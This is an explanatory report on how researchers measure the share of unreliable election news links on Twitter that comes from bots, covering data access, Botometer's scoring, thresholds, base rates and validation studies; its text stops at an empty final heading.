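# Bots and the spread of unreliable news links on Twitter during elections

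## What is being counted: bots, unreliable links and shares of the traffic

For more than a decade, people shared news articles during election campaigns on Twitter, which Elon Musk renamed X in July 2023. Some of the links led to sites that often publish false or misleading stories or skip basic newsroom checks. Since the 2016 US presidential election, journalists, politicians and researchers have often blamed bots, which are accounts that post through software, for spreading these links. Researchers have spent about ten years trying to measure how much of the traffic came from bots rather than people, and their answers look hard to reconcile.

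In *The Spread of Low-Credibility Content by Social Bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) classed 6% of the accounts in their sample as likely bots and found that these accounts posted 31% of the links to low-credibility articles. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) reached a rather different conclusion, stated in their title, *Bots Are Less Central than Verified Accounts during Contentious Political Events*. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* and found no scientific consensus on the role of bots in spreading disinformation.

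Both findings could be right. Shao and colleagues counted posts, while González-Bailón and De Domenico looked at which accounts were central to the flow of messages. A bot that posts all day with no audience scores high on the first measure and close to zero on the second. People do dispute how well bots can be detected, but some of the disagreement comes from using the same words for different quantities.

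### Kinds of account

A bot is an account that posts wholly or mainly through software. It need not be deceptive or malicious. A newspaper's account that posts every headline as soon as it appears is a bot, and so is an account that announces earthquakes. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024) mention bots that share disaster information and new research papers. They also point out that bots built with good intentions can still spread unreliable content. In one experiment, simple, politically neutral bots began to post low-credibility material after several months of contact with other accounts.

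"Social bot" is used less consistently. In its narrow sense it means a bot that passes for a person, such as an account with a retired teacher's photograph and biography whose posts all come from a program. Cresci and colleagues use it for any account that is "totally or partially automated" and treat it as a synonym for "bot", so their definition also covers the newspaper's headline feed.

The definition also includes cyborgs, accounts run by people who automate some of their posting. For example, a campaign volunteer might write replies by hand but use software to retweet everything the candidate posts. A researcher who counts an account as human if it can hold a conversation will count the volunteer as human. A detector built to catch partial automation will flag the same account, and the researcher will record a false positive, a human account wrongly labelled as a bot.

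Definitions also differ for more ordinary accounts. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies* (2022), by Gallwitz and Kreil, attacked the whole field. Cresci and colleagues criticise the pair for labelling automatic news-headline feeds as human. Cresci's co-authors include builders of Botometer, the disputed detector, so they have a stake in the argument. But whoever is right about the detector, the same feed is counted as a bot in one study and as a person in another, though nobody disagrees about what it does.

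A person can run a fake account without any software, as when a paid worker types each post while posing as "a mother of three in Ohio". Press reports often call such accounts bots, but researchers tend to call them trolls or sock puppets.

Coordinated accounts act together in a way that suggests common direction. If twenty accounts post the same link within the same minute, day after day, they may be controlled by one program, a group of employees, or party volunteers using a group chat. Yang and colleagues note that such accounts often look normal individually and that not all are automated. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, warn that apparent coordination can also arise spontaneously, for example when many people react to the same event.

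### What makes a link unreliable

Most researchers judge the reliability of the site rather than of each article, because there are too many articles to read. They compare the web address in each post with a list of low-credibility sources and count every match as an unreliable news link. The early lists came from fact-checkers and journalists, who recorded the sites whose stories they repeatedly debunked. NewsGuard, a company, sells more systematic ratings. Its staff score news sites from 0 to 100 on criteria such as whether a site corrects its errors and discloses its owner, and researchers commonly treat a score below 60 as unreliable. The Iffy+ list merges the lists of several fact-checkers and raters.

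Site lists are easy to use, and two teams with the same list will get the same labels. But the lists both overcount and undercount unreliable content. Low-credibility sites also publish football results and accurate agency reports, and every link to those counts as unreliable. The lists miss false stories in respected newspapers and false claims typed into a post or shown in a screenshot. A rating for YouTube as a whole would be useless for judging a single video. Raters also miss sites that are very new or in languages they don't read, which matters for elections outside the English-speaking world and for any site set up a month before the vote.

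Other researchers start from articles or claims that fact-checkers have ruled false, which identifies falsehood more directly than a list of unreliable sites does. But fact-checkers tend to choose claims that already have an audience, so these samples include little of the junk that bots post and few people read. This probably makes bots look less important than they would in a study based on site lists.

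Researchers can also make their results circular by using bot activity to rate a site's reliability. Malkamäki and colleagues describe MisVis, a tool that shows how many of the Twitter users mentioning a given website are bots according to Botometer. This number is useful background, but anyone who let it influence the site's rating could no longer use that rating to test whether bots favour unreliable sites.

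Malkamäki and colleagues say that disinformation commonly means the *intentional* spread of false content, and that there is usually no direct way to verify intent. Site lists and fact-checks don't reveal it either. A person who shares a false story because he believes it has posted an unreliable news link, and so has a journalist who links to the story to mock it. A campaign can also mislead people by making accurate articles look far more popular than they are. A count of unreliable links can therefore be too high or too low as a count of disinformation, and there is usually no way to tell which.

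### Shares of what?

Users can share a link in an original post, a retweet, a reply or a post that mentions another account. A retweet repeats somebody else's post to the user's own followers, and researchers often count it as a post like any other. A reply answers another post. A mention includes another account's name with an @ sign, so that Twitter notifies the owner. Twitter's data connects each retweet to the original author, even when the person who retweeted the post saw it through a third account, so researchers must partly guess the route a link took between users.

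Suppose 100 accounts post a total of 1,000 unreliable links in the last week of a campaign. Five of the accounts are bots, and they post 300 of the links, so bots are 5% of the accounts and make 30% of the posts. If each bot post gets 10 views and each human post gets 100, the bots' posts get 300 × 10 = 3,000 views and the humans' posts get 700 × 100 = 70,000. Bots then account for about 4% of the 73,000 views.

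Suppose the posts also divide into 400 original posts, 60 of them by bots, and 600 retweets, 240 of them by bots.

| What the researcher counts | By bots | In all | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that posted an unreliable link | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Posts with an unreliable link | 300 | 1,000 | 30% |
| Original posts with an unreliable link | 60 | 400 | 15% |
| Retweets with an unreliable link | 240 | 600 | 40% |
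| Views of unreliable links | 3,000 | 73,000 | 4% |

A newspaper could accurately call any of these percentages "the bots' share", so a reader who saw both 40% and 4% would reasonably conclude that one of them was wrong.

Bots' share of all unreliable links doesn't show what bots mostly post. If the five bots posted 6,000 times that week, mainly weather reports and sports scores, then unreliable links are 5% of their output. A different set of bots might post only unreliable links and still account for a very small share of all the unreliable links posted.

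The 4% figure may understate the role of bots, because people retweet them. If 100 of the human retweets repeat posts that bots wrote, they bring in 10,000 views, and the share of views in which a bot had some part rises from 4% to almost 18%. Whether to attribute those views to the bot or to the person who retweeted it depends partly on whether the person would have found and shared the article anyway.

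The share of bots depends on which accounts are counted, as well as on the unit. In the example, 5% is the share of bots among accounts that posted at least one unreliable link. Yang and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. That figure covers all active accounts, the great majority of which did not spread such links, so it doesn't measure how much election traffic was automated.

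Views are probably what most people care about, but they have been the hardest figure for researchers to get. Twitter only began showing view counts publicly in December 2022. Before that, researchers had to estimate exposure from who followed whom, or use retweets as a rough sign that somebody had read a post.

### Where the data came from

Researchers collected most of the evidence through Twitter's API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. With the filtered stream, a researcher registered keywords or web addresses and Twitter sent matching posts as they appeared, up to roughly 1% of all posts on the platform. The search service returned earlier posts, and from 2021 approved academics could search the full archive free of charge. The Decahose was a paid feed of a random 10% of all public posts.

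The choice of channel can change the bots' measured share. Search returns only posts that still exist, so when Twitter suspended a network of bots, their posts disappeared from later searches, but researchers who had recorded the stream still had them. The Decahose, a 10% sample of posts, can raise the bots' share of accounts because accounts that post more are more likely to appear in it. In the example, each bot posts 60 links, and the chance that at least one is sampled is 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or more than 99%. A person posts about seven links and has only a little better than an even chance of appearing. The sample would contain all five bots but only about 51 of the 95 people, so the bots' share of accounts would rise from 5% to about 9%. Their share of posts would stay at about 30%.

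Free access to Twitter's API ended in 2023. Yang and colleagues report that many projects relying on Twitter data stopped or went on hold, including studies of social bots. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, describes a "post-API" environment in which demand for independent evidence has outgrown the supply. Bot operators were less affected because, as Cresci and colleagues explain, they can run accounts directly, using disposable or virtual mobile phones, without the API. They also warn that bots powered by generative AI evade current detectors, and researchers now struggle to collect fresh examples to train better ones. Most evidence on bots and election links therefore describes Twitter before 2023 and is a weak guide to X today.

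Anyone can still buy data from X. In February 2026 X moved its API to payment by use and kept free access only for public-benefit apps, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). X caps pay-per-use plans at 3 million posts read per month, and larger customers need an Enterprise contract. OpenTweet's *X API Pay-Per-Use* lists a price of $0.005 for each post read, though the page is partly an advertisement because OpenTweet sells a rival way of posting to X. If the price is right, collecting 14 million posts, about the number that Shao and colleagues analysed, would cost $70,000 and take five months. OpenTweet also lists a price of $0.20 for publishing a post with a link, against $0.015 for one without. An honest news feed that uses the API pays the higher price for each link, while a covert operator can avoid the charge by posting from phones.

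Researchers can get data more cheaply under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to open data to those who study "systemic risks" in the EU, including risks to elections. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the two kinds of access. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Article 40(4), fully in effect since October 2025, covers internal data and requires approval from a national regulator. Applicants for public data don't need a university post or an address in the EU. Their research must contribute to understanding risks in the EU, so a comparison of influence campaigns in several countries can qualify, but a study of an American election alone probably would not.

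For a long time, researchers could seldom use this right in practice. Marsh and Seiling report that X had no process for assessing applications in the first five months and that its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, €40 million of it for failures over researchers' access.

Researchers have also gone to court for access to data. In February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, access to public data around Hungary's April election. The data included the reach and engagement of posts, according to the Cyprus Mail's *German court orders X to share data on Hungary's election content* (2026). Most older studies lacked data on reach. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who write from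 the winning side, explain that the order lifted X's usual quotas until 30 June 2026 and that the court recognised access as a right researchers can enforce themselves. They concede that other German courts can decide differently.

In July 2026 the European Commission announced that X would give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting them by contract from collecting it automatically from the website (scraping), according to *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then undergo an outside audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission thought the plan was insufficient.

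Free access may not give researchers complete data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X has promised "appropriate volumes of data", a phrase nobody has defined. They had tested the research interfaces of other platforms by recording what dummy accounts saw during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections and then requesting the same posts. On Instagram, a minimum follower count alone excluded 49% of the posts the accounts had seen. On TikTok, around a fifth of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the proportion was about twice as high for political posts. If X set similar limits, the data would be missing small accounts and deleted posts, both of which are needed to study bots.

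Researchers are further from getting internal data, which could include signals about accounts that outsiders never see. Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that researchers had filed almost 50 requests to the large platforms by May 2026, and that none had yet led to access. Meanwhile, X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. The US Justice Department applied to support X in September 2026, according to Cook and Chan in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). Samuel warns in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (2026) that if X wins, the ruling could change the obligations that researchers now depend on.

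## How researchers sort accounts into bots and humans

Few bot operators label their accounts. For a study of links on Twitter, the Pew Research Center searched 140,545 profiles for the word fragments "bot" and "automat" (*Methodology*, 2018). It found 636 matches, less than half of one percent, and not all of those accounts were automated. Researchers therefore have to infer automation from an account's public activity. Their methods range from counting posts to machine learning, and each identifies a somewhat different set of accounts.

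### Counting posts

The simplest rule sorts accounts by how often they post. In 2016, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute treated an account as highly automated if it posted about 50 or more times a day on the topic they were studying. This rate is the account's total posts on the topic divided by the number of days covered. Anyone who has kept the posts can repeat the calculation years later, even if Twitter has since suspended the accounts.

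Fifty posts in a 16-hour day is one every 19 minutes. Software can do that easily, but so can a committed supporter who spends the day retweeting. The rule also misses quieter bots. In the earlier example, each of the five bots posted 60 unreliable links in a week, or about nine a day, so on those posts alone all five would have counted as human. An operator who knows the rule can set the software to stop at 49 posts a day. Gallwitz and Kreil complain that social bot studies that don't rely on a detector use "crude and questionable heuristics" instead.

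A more basic problem is that the rule is partly circular. If researchers define bots as the accounts that post most, they will find that bots post a large share of the traffic, even if people run those accounts.

*Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) lists other early rules. Researchers looked for accounts that followed far more people than followed them, were only a few weeks old, or repeated the same content. Operators could get round these rules too, by changing what their bots posted or how often.

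### Labelling by hand

A person who reads an account's profile and posts can consider much more than a count. For *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) labelled 3,000 accounts as human, bot or undecided with the help of four volunteers. The labellers looked at each account's profile, its posts and retweets, and its interactions with other users. They had examples of both kinds of account but no precise instructions, because the team thought no simple set of rules could tell bots from humans.

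If an account retweets every message from another account within seconds, software is almost certainly doing it. Twitter's data also included the name of the app that sent each post, and an app made for automatic posting is better evidence of a bot than a stock profile photograph. But many people connected services such as YouTube and Instagram to Twitter, so that each upload produced a post. Varol and colleagues found that their detector wrongly flagged some people as bots for this reason. They suspected that a few had stopped using Twitter altogether while their connected apps went on posting. Posts at exact hourly intervals suggest a scheduler, but newsrooms and campaign offices also use schedulers, and a bot operator can add random delays to avoid the pattern.

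When two labellers looked at the same account, they agreed 75% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Varol and colleagues say these results suggest high confidence in the labels, but a kappa of 0.41 seems low for that claim.

People who label accounts by hand can also agree on the wrong label. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) cites an experiment in which hundreds of tech-savvy social media users recognised older bots 91% of the time but newer ones only 24% of the time. Hand-labelled datasets may therefore contain many sophisticated bots labelled as human, and researchers use these datasets to train and test their detectors.

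Varol and colleagues used software to classify 14 million accounts because labeling them by hand would have taken too long. Each label took about 35 seconds, so one person working full-time would have needed almost 70 years.

### How Botometer computes a score

Researchers at Indiana University and the University of Southern California opened the bot-detection software BotOrNot, later renamed Botometer, to the public in May 2014. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) report in *BotOrNot* that it received more than a million requests in under two years. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, describe it as the established tool in the social sciences for estimating how many bots a dataset contains.

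Botometer is a supervised classifier, meaning that its builders trained it to tell bots from humans using accounts already labelled as one or the other. The 2017 version started from about 15,000 bot accounts and 16,000 human ones. Other researchers had caught the bots with honeypots, bait accounts that a person would have little reason to follow.

The program downloads up to 200 of an account's recent posts and up to 100 recent posts in which others mention it. It turns them into 1,150 numbers, called features. Some describe the profile, including the account's age, the digits in its name and whether it still has the default picture. Others describe the accounts it exchanges retweets and mentions with, and the networks these exchanges form. The rest cover the timing, language and emotional tone of posts.

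The program uses so many features partly because it records eight statistics for many of the things it measures. For the gaps between posts, it stores the shortest, longest, average and median gap, the spread, two measures of the distribution's shape, and the entropy, which is high when the gaps are hard to predict. A script that posts every hour on the hour has almost no spread and very low entropy.

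A random forest then converts the features into a score. It consists of 100 decision trees, each a series of tests such as whether the account follows ten times as many users as it has followers. The algorithm builds every tree from a different random selection of the labelled accounts, so two trees can classify the same account differently. If 70 of the 100 trees classify an account as a bot, its raw bot score is 0.7.

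### What an AUC of 0.94 means

Varol and colleagues report the detector's performance as the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. As the threshold is lowered from 1 to 0, the detector catches more bots but also flags more people. The ROC curve plots the share of bots caught against the share of people flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person.

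Suppose three bots score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three people score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a bot with a person, and the bot has the higher score in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

Botometer scored 0.95 on the honeypot bots and their human counterparts, but only 0.85 on newer accounts that its developers had labelled by hand. After they retrained it on both collections, it scored 0.94, the figure Shao and colleagues cite in support of their study of low-credibility links.

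Botometer's AUC of 0.94 measures how well its scores rank bots above humans, before anyone chooses a threshold. It doesn't account for how rare bots are in the population, so it doesn't mean that 94% of the accounts Botometer flags are bots. The test accounts also resembled the training accounts, because the team split one set of labelled accounts into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. Some of the labels came from people who agreed only 75% of the time, so the figure partly measures how well the program matches their judgments.

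Most of the thousand features add little to a classifier's performance. Varol and colleagues got an AUC of 0.9 using only the ten best features, and more than 0.9 using only profile data.

### From scores to probabilities

A raw score of 0.7 means that 70% of the trees classified the account as a bot, but many users read it as a 70% chance that the account was a bot. To bring the scores closer to what users expected, Botometer's builders calibrated them by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the labelled accounts. After calibration, about 70% of the training accounts with a score near 0.7 are labelled as bots. The curve keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC does not change.

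Calibration still reflects the mix of accounts in the training data, where bots are far more common than on Twitter. Yang and colleagues explain how version 3 dealt with this by adding a second number, the complete automation probability (CAP). It uses Bayes' rule, where S is an account's bot score:

P(bot | S) = 0.15 × P(S | bot) / [0.15 × P(S | bot) + 0.85 × P(S | human)]

P(S | bot) is the probability that a bot gets the score S, and P(S | human) is the probability that a human does. Botometer's builders estimated both from the training data. The prior, 0.15, is the assumed share of bots among all accounts. Since version 4, released in 2020, S has meant "this score or higher".

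If 150 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector scores 60% of bots and 2% of humans above 0.8, then 90 bots and 17 humans score above 0.8. The complete automation probability (CAP) at that score is therefore 90/107, or 84%. If only 50 of the 1,000 accounts were bots, the same detector would score 30 bots and 19 humans above 0.8, and the CAP would fall to 61%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 15% of accounts are bots, and that figure came from Botometer itself. Varol and colleagues ran the 2017 version on 14 million active, English-language accounts. Models trained only on the old honeypot bots gave an estimate of 9%, and models trained only on the newer hand labels gave estimates of up to 15%. Botometer's builders used the higher figure as their prior, but that figure may be quite wrong for accounts that share political links in the last week of a campaign.

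The term "false positive rate" can also mislead. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a tutorial for social scientists, gives the example of an account with a raw score of 0.96 and a CAP of 90%. A researcher who used 0.96 as the threshold could expect 90% of the flagged accounts to be bots, which is a precision of 90%. The tutorial calls the other 10% a "false positive rate". Statisticians normally use that term for the share of all people whom a test wrongly flags, which is usually much smaller. In the example with 150 bots, people make up 16% of the flagged accounts, but the detector flags only 2% of people.

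### Choosing a threshold

Researchers who want to state what share of links came from bots normally have to choose a threshold, a score above which they count an account as a bot. Varol and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the one that sorted the most labelled accounts correctly. Shao and colleagues used 0.5, the most common choice. The Pew Research Center used 0.43 after running its own checks, and *Botometer 101* cites other studies that used 0.7 and 0.8.

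The choice of bot-score threshold can reverse a result. To demonstrate this, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer compared tweets about Apple's shares with tweets about two cryptocurrencies. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the tweets about each cryptocurrency than of those about Apple, but at 0.7 they had posted a larger share of the Apple tweets. Many of the cryptocurrency tweets came from accounts that scored around 0.6, while more of the Apple tweets came from accounts that scored close to 1. The samples were small and provide little evidence about either market, but the same reversal could occur in a comparison of unreliable and reliable news links.

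Where possible, Yang and colleagues prefer to compare whole distributions of scores rather than use a threshold. If a study needs a threshold, they suggest repeating the analysis with several. The tutorial's preferred way to choose one is to label some accounts from the study's own data by hand and see which threshold works best on them. This is sensible, but it again depends on how well people recognise bots.

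Scores also change over time, because Botometer uses an account's latest posts. In the tutorial's example, the score of an account that posted about 16 times a week rose and fell throughout the period from September 2020 to November 2021. A researcher who collects tweets during a campaign and scores the accounts the following spring is partly measuring what those accounts did after the vote.

Language causes problems for bot detection in elections outside the English-speaking world. Features such as the number of adjectives are designed for English text, and Varol and colleagues found that the model tended to give high bot scores to people who posted in several languages. Botometer therefore offers a second score that leaves out the language features. The tutorial warns against mixing the two scores in one analysis, because they come from different classifiers.

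### Later versions of Botometer

Version 4 replaced the single forest with several, one for humans and one for each type of bot, including spammers, fake followers, bots that post about stocks, and "astroturf" accounts, which are mostly political. CNetS, the Indiana University research centre behind the tool, explains in *Botometer V4* (2020) that it made the change because human accounts behave much alike while bots come in many types. For example, a purchased follower may never post, while a spammer posts all day.

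Each classifier gives the account a score. A low score from the human classifier indicates a person, so the program subtracts that score from 1 before picking the highest number. If the human classifier gives 0.3, the spam classifier 0.4 and the fake-follower classifier 0.8, the program compares 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. It classes the account as a fake follower and calibrates the 0.8 to produce the final score.

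Version 4 of Botometer, a bot detector, has an AUC of 0.99 on its training collections, which contain about 37,600 bots and 26,400 people. Almost half of the bots (17,882) come from one set of spam bots. The "political-bots" set contains only 62, and the astroturf set contains 505. Some of the other collections also include political accounts, but a researcher studying an election is still relying on a detector trained mostly on other kinds of accounts.

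Detectors often do badly on unfamiliar accounts. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on one collection of labeled accounts and tested it on another. Many of the AUC scores were low, and some were below 0.5, meaning the model tended to give people higher scores than bots. The collections apparently reflect conflicting definitions of a bot. *Botometer 101* adds that scores from different versions are usually not comparable. If one study scored a 2016 election with version 2 and another scored a 2020 election with version 4, a higher share of bots in 2020 could come entirely from the change of detector.

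Scoring accounts was also slow because Twitter's API let one user fetch the posts of at most 43,200 accounts a day. A study of several million accounts could take months. BotometerLite, released with version 4 of Botometer, uses only profile data, such as an account's age and its numbers of followers and posts, so a researcher could score up to 8.6 million accounts a day.

BotometerLite is useful for studying past elections. Every tweet that researchers collected came with a copy of the author's profile as it stood at that moment. From that copy, they can score the account as it was during the campaign, even if Twitter later suspended it. Version 4 can't do this unless somebody also saved the account's posts.

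BotometerLite loses accuracy on some types of bot because it doesn't analyze what an account posts or whom it retweets. Its builders tried every combination of eight training collections and chose a model that used five. They chose it partly because its results agreed with those of the full Botometer, so when both tools flag the same accounts, the second result only weakly confirms the first.

After Twitter ended free API access in 2023, Botometer could no longer fetch accounts. Its successor, Botometer X, appeared in June 2024 and works as an archive. According to *Botometer X Python API*, from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, it returns BotometerLite scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, so it has no archived scores for accounts opened later. It can also calculate new scores from data that users supply, according to the university's *Botometer Pro Api*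 page. In practice, users have to buy that data from X or obtain it under the Digital Services Act.

### Looking for groups

The methods described so far all judge one account at a time. Cresci argues that this no longer works for the better bots, which resemble people more than they resemble older bots. But an operator usually runs many accounts, and accounts under one controller tend to leave traces in common. Cresci surveyed 236 detectors and found that in 2018, for the first time, researchers proposed more methods for finding groups of accounts than for classifying single accounts.

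Group methods compare the activity of many accounts and measure how alike each pair is. The measure might count the links both accounts shared, the posts both retweeted, or the times both acted within a few seconds of each other. A clustering algorithm then groups the accounts that are suspiciously similar. Most of these methods need no labelled examples, so they avoid disputes over which accounts in the training data are bots.

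One system that Cresci describes writes each account's history as a string of letters. With O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply, a morning's activity might read ORRPRO. The program then searches for long sequences that many accounts share. If people chose among the three actions at random, the chance of two accounts matching on a given run of 20 actions would be about 1 in 3.5 billion. Real people are less random, and two people who only retweet have identical strings.

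The system labels every account that has a long sequence in common with others as a bot. This is hard to justify because paid staff working through the same list of links could produce the same sequence. Group methods detect coordination rather than automation, so they would also miss a single bot that posts headlines all day on its own.

Methods that look for accounts sharing the same links also need a cutoff, as Botometer does. Two accounts that share the same ten obscure articles in the same order are much stronger evidence of coordination than two that share the day's biggest story. Researchers have to decide how rare a shared link must be, and how close in time two posts must be, to count as suspicious. A loose cutoff would flag ordinary supporters of the same candidate.

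Cresci recommends that researchers measure inauthentic coordination instead of classifying individual accounts. This may well suit a platform deciding which networks to remove, but it would not measure how much of the traffic was automated.

The loss of data has also limited the tools for this work. OSoMe's *Archived Projects* page lists BotSlayer, which helped users detect coordination and bot amplification on Twitter, as unavailable. The lab's *Open Source* code still includes a library for finding coordinated campaigns, but users must supply the posts themselves.

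### What language models have changed

Repetitive or clumsy text used to be a useful clue that an account was a bot. Yang and colleagues report that the variety of an account's words and the emotional tone of its posts were among the best signals for spotting "social spambots", which attacked or supported political candidates. But a language model can write thousands of fluent, distinct posts. Ferrara expects detectors that depend on wording to perform poorly on accounts that use these models, and notes that even expert readers struggled to recognise text from GPT-2, released in 2019.

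Other clues should remain more reliable, because writing posts with a language model doesn't by itself hide that an account is two weeks old, posts at four in the morning or always retweets the same thirty accounts. But an operator can use other software to vary the timing and, as Cresci noted in 2020, can also generate the profile picture.

In 2023 Yang and Menczer described fox8, a network of Twitter accounts that posted text from a language model. They found it because some accounts had tweeted the model's refusals to carry out a request. Yang and colleagues cite the discovery as evidence that bot operators had begun to use advanced AI. A search for refusals misses any operator who filters out a few stock phrases before posting, so networks found this way can't show how common accounts that use language models are.

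Newer detectors try to combine several kinds of clue. *Machine Learning Based Bot Detection on X* (2026) presents one that uses the timing and meaning of an account's posts. Few recent accounts have been reliably labelled as bot or human, so Ferrara suggests using AI agents to generate artificial examples. A detector trained on those would learn to recognise the researchers' own bots, which might behave quite differently from an election campaign's bots.

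## How well the detectors do when checked

Botometer's developers tested it mainly on accounts that resembled its training data. Other researchers have since used it to score accounts whose owners' identities they already knew, and have closely examined accounts that earlier studies had counted as bots. Botometer did much worse in these checks than its published AUC suggests, though the gap depends heavily on which accounts are scored.

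### Known accounts, scored every day

For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser requested scores from version 3 of Botometer once a day for 4,134 accounts, from March to June 2019. The humans included 516 German members of parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. Most of the bots, 928 of them, came from Botwiki, a catalogue of creative bots, or were similar accounts that openly describe themselves as automated. The sample also included 27 German-language bots and 2,161 accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand and that Botometer's developers had used to train it.

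This choice of accounts should have favoured Botometer, because a person could recognise most of the politicians and most of the bots at a glance. The AUC for the whole collection was 0.85. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser got 0.93 when they compared the 928 bots with the American politicians and 0.77 when they compared the same bots with the German politicians, so the difference came entirely from the politicians' accounts. Even the American result may overstate Botometer's accuracy. Gallwitz and Kreil found that 47% of members of Congress scored above 0.5 in April 2018 but only 0.4% in May 2019, and they suspect that the developers added these accounts to the training data in between.

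An AUC does not depend on how rare bots are, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also calculated precision and recall. They resampled their accounts so that 15% were bots, the share that Botometer's developers assume for Twitter, and used a Botometer threshold of 0.76 from an earlier study of German politics. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, was 0.59. Recall, the share of all bots that are flagged, was 0.2. When the German politicians were the only humans in the sample, precision fell to 0.24 and recall was about 0.1.

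The scores also changed over time. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser counted the accounts whose bot score crossed a threshold during the three months. They did the same for the complete automation probability (CAP), using a threshold of 0.25 that other researchers had chosen.

| Accounts | Crossed a bot score of 0.76 | Crossed a CAP of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots, mostly in English | 27.2% | 37.5% |
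| German-language bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Bots labelled by Varol and colleagues | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Humans labelled by Varol and colleagues | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

One crossing in about 90 daily scores is a strict standard, and the German-language figure is based on six of 27 bots. But most researchers score each account once, so running the same study a month later would have given them a somewhat different list of bots, even if the total had stayed about the same.

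Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians might really have automated part of their posting, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser examined all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76. One had linked her Facebook page to Twitter, so that each Facebook post also appeared as a tweet. Most of the others had not been posting.

The main weakness of this test is that an account that posts computer-generated art has little in common with one that pushes a candidate. Botometer's training data also contain far more spam than art, so its recall for election spam could be well above 0.2. It could also be lower because, unlike the owner of an art bot, an operator who wants to deceive people has a reason to hide the automation.

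### When bots are rare

Researchers rarely know the base rate, the true share of bots among the accounts they study. Precision depends on the base rate, so the figure of 0.59 holds only where 15% of accounts are bots.

The false positive rate, the share of all humans that the detector flags, can be calculated from the published figures. In a population of 100,000 accounts with 15,000 bots, a recall of 0.2 means Botometer flags 3,000 bots. If those are 59% of all flagged accounts, it also flags about 2,100 humans. The false positive rate is therefore about 2.5% of the 85,000 humans, even though humans make up 41% of the flagged accounts.

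If only 2% of the 100,000 accounts are bots, Botometer flags 400 of the 2,000 bots and 2,450 of the 98,000 humans, so precision is 400/2,850, or 14%. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but about six out of seven flagged accounts now belong to humans. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

| Real bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Share of accounts flagged | Precision |
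|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3,000 | 2,125 | 5.1% | 59% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2,375 | 3.4% | 30% |
| 3% | 600 | 2,425 | 3.0% | 20% |
| 2% | 400 | 2,450 | 2.9% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 2,488 | 2.6% | 4% |

The real share of bots in the table varies by a factor of 30, while the flagged share only doubles. At a base rate of 3%, the flagged share is correct because the number of missed bots equals the number of wrongly flagged humans. Even then, four out of five flagged accounts belong to humans, so a description of bot behavior based on those accounts would mostly describe human behavior.

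A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them. The flagged share has two parts, the bots caught and the humans wrongly flagged:

measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example with 2% bots, Botometer flags 2.85% of accounts. The correction gives (2.85 − 2.5) / (20 − 2.5) = 0.35/17.5, or 2%, which is the true share.

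When bots are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate were 2% instead of 2.5%, the same measured share would imply 4.7% bots. If it were 3%, the estimate would be negative. The formula also becomes unreliable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because the denominator is then close to zero and the detector is hardly better than chance. The error rates must also come from the same kind of accounts as those being studied, because they can differ widely between groups. The figures for the German politicians, for example, imply a false positive rate of about 5.6%, more than twice the rate for the whole collection.

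Even a perfect correction to the estimated number of bot accounts would not correct the estimated share of posts that come from bots. If the humans a detector wrongly flags post more than other humans, they inflate the bots' share of posts by more than their number suggests. A researcher who counts links would need to know how often the detector attributes links to bots or humans incorrectly.

### The followers of German parties

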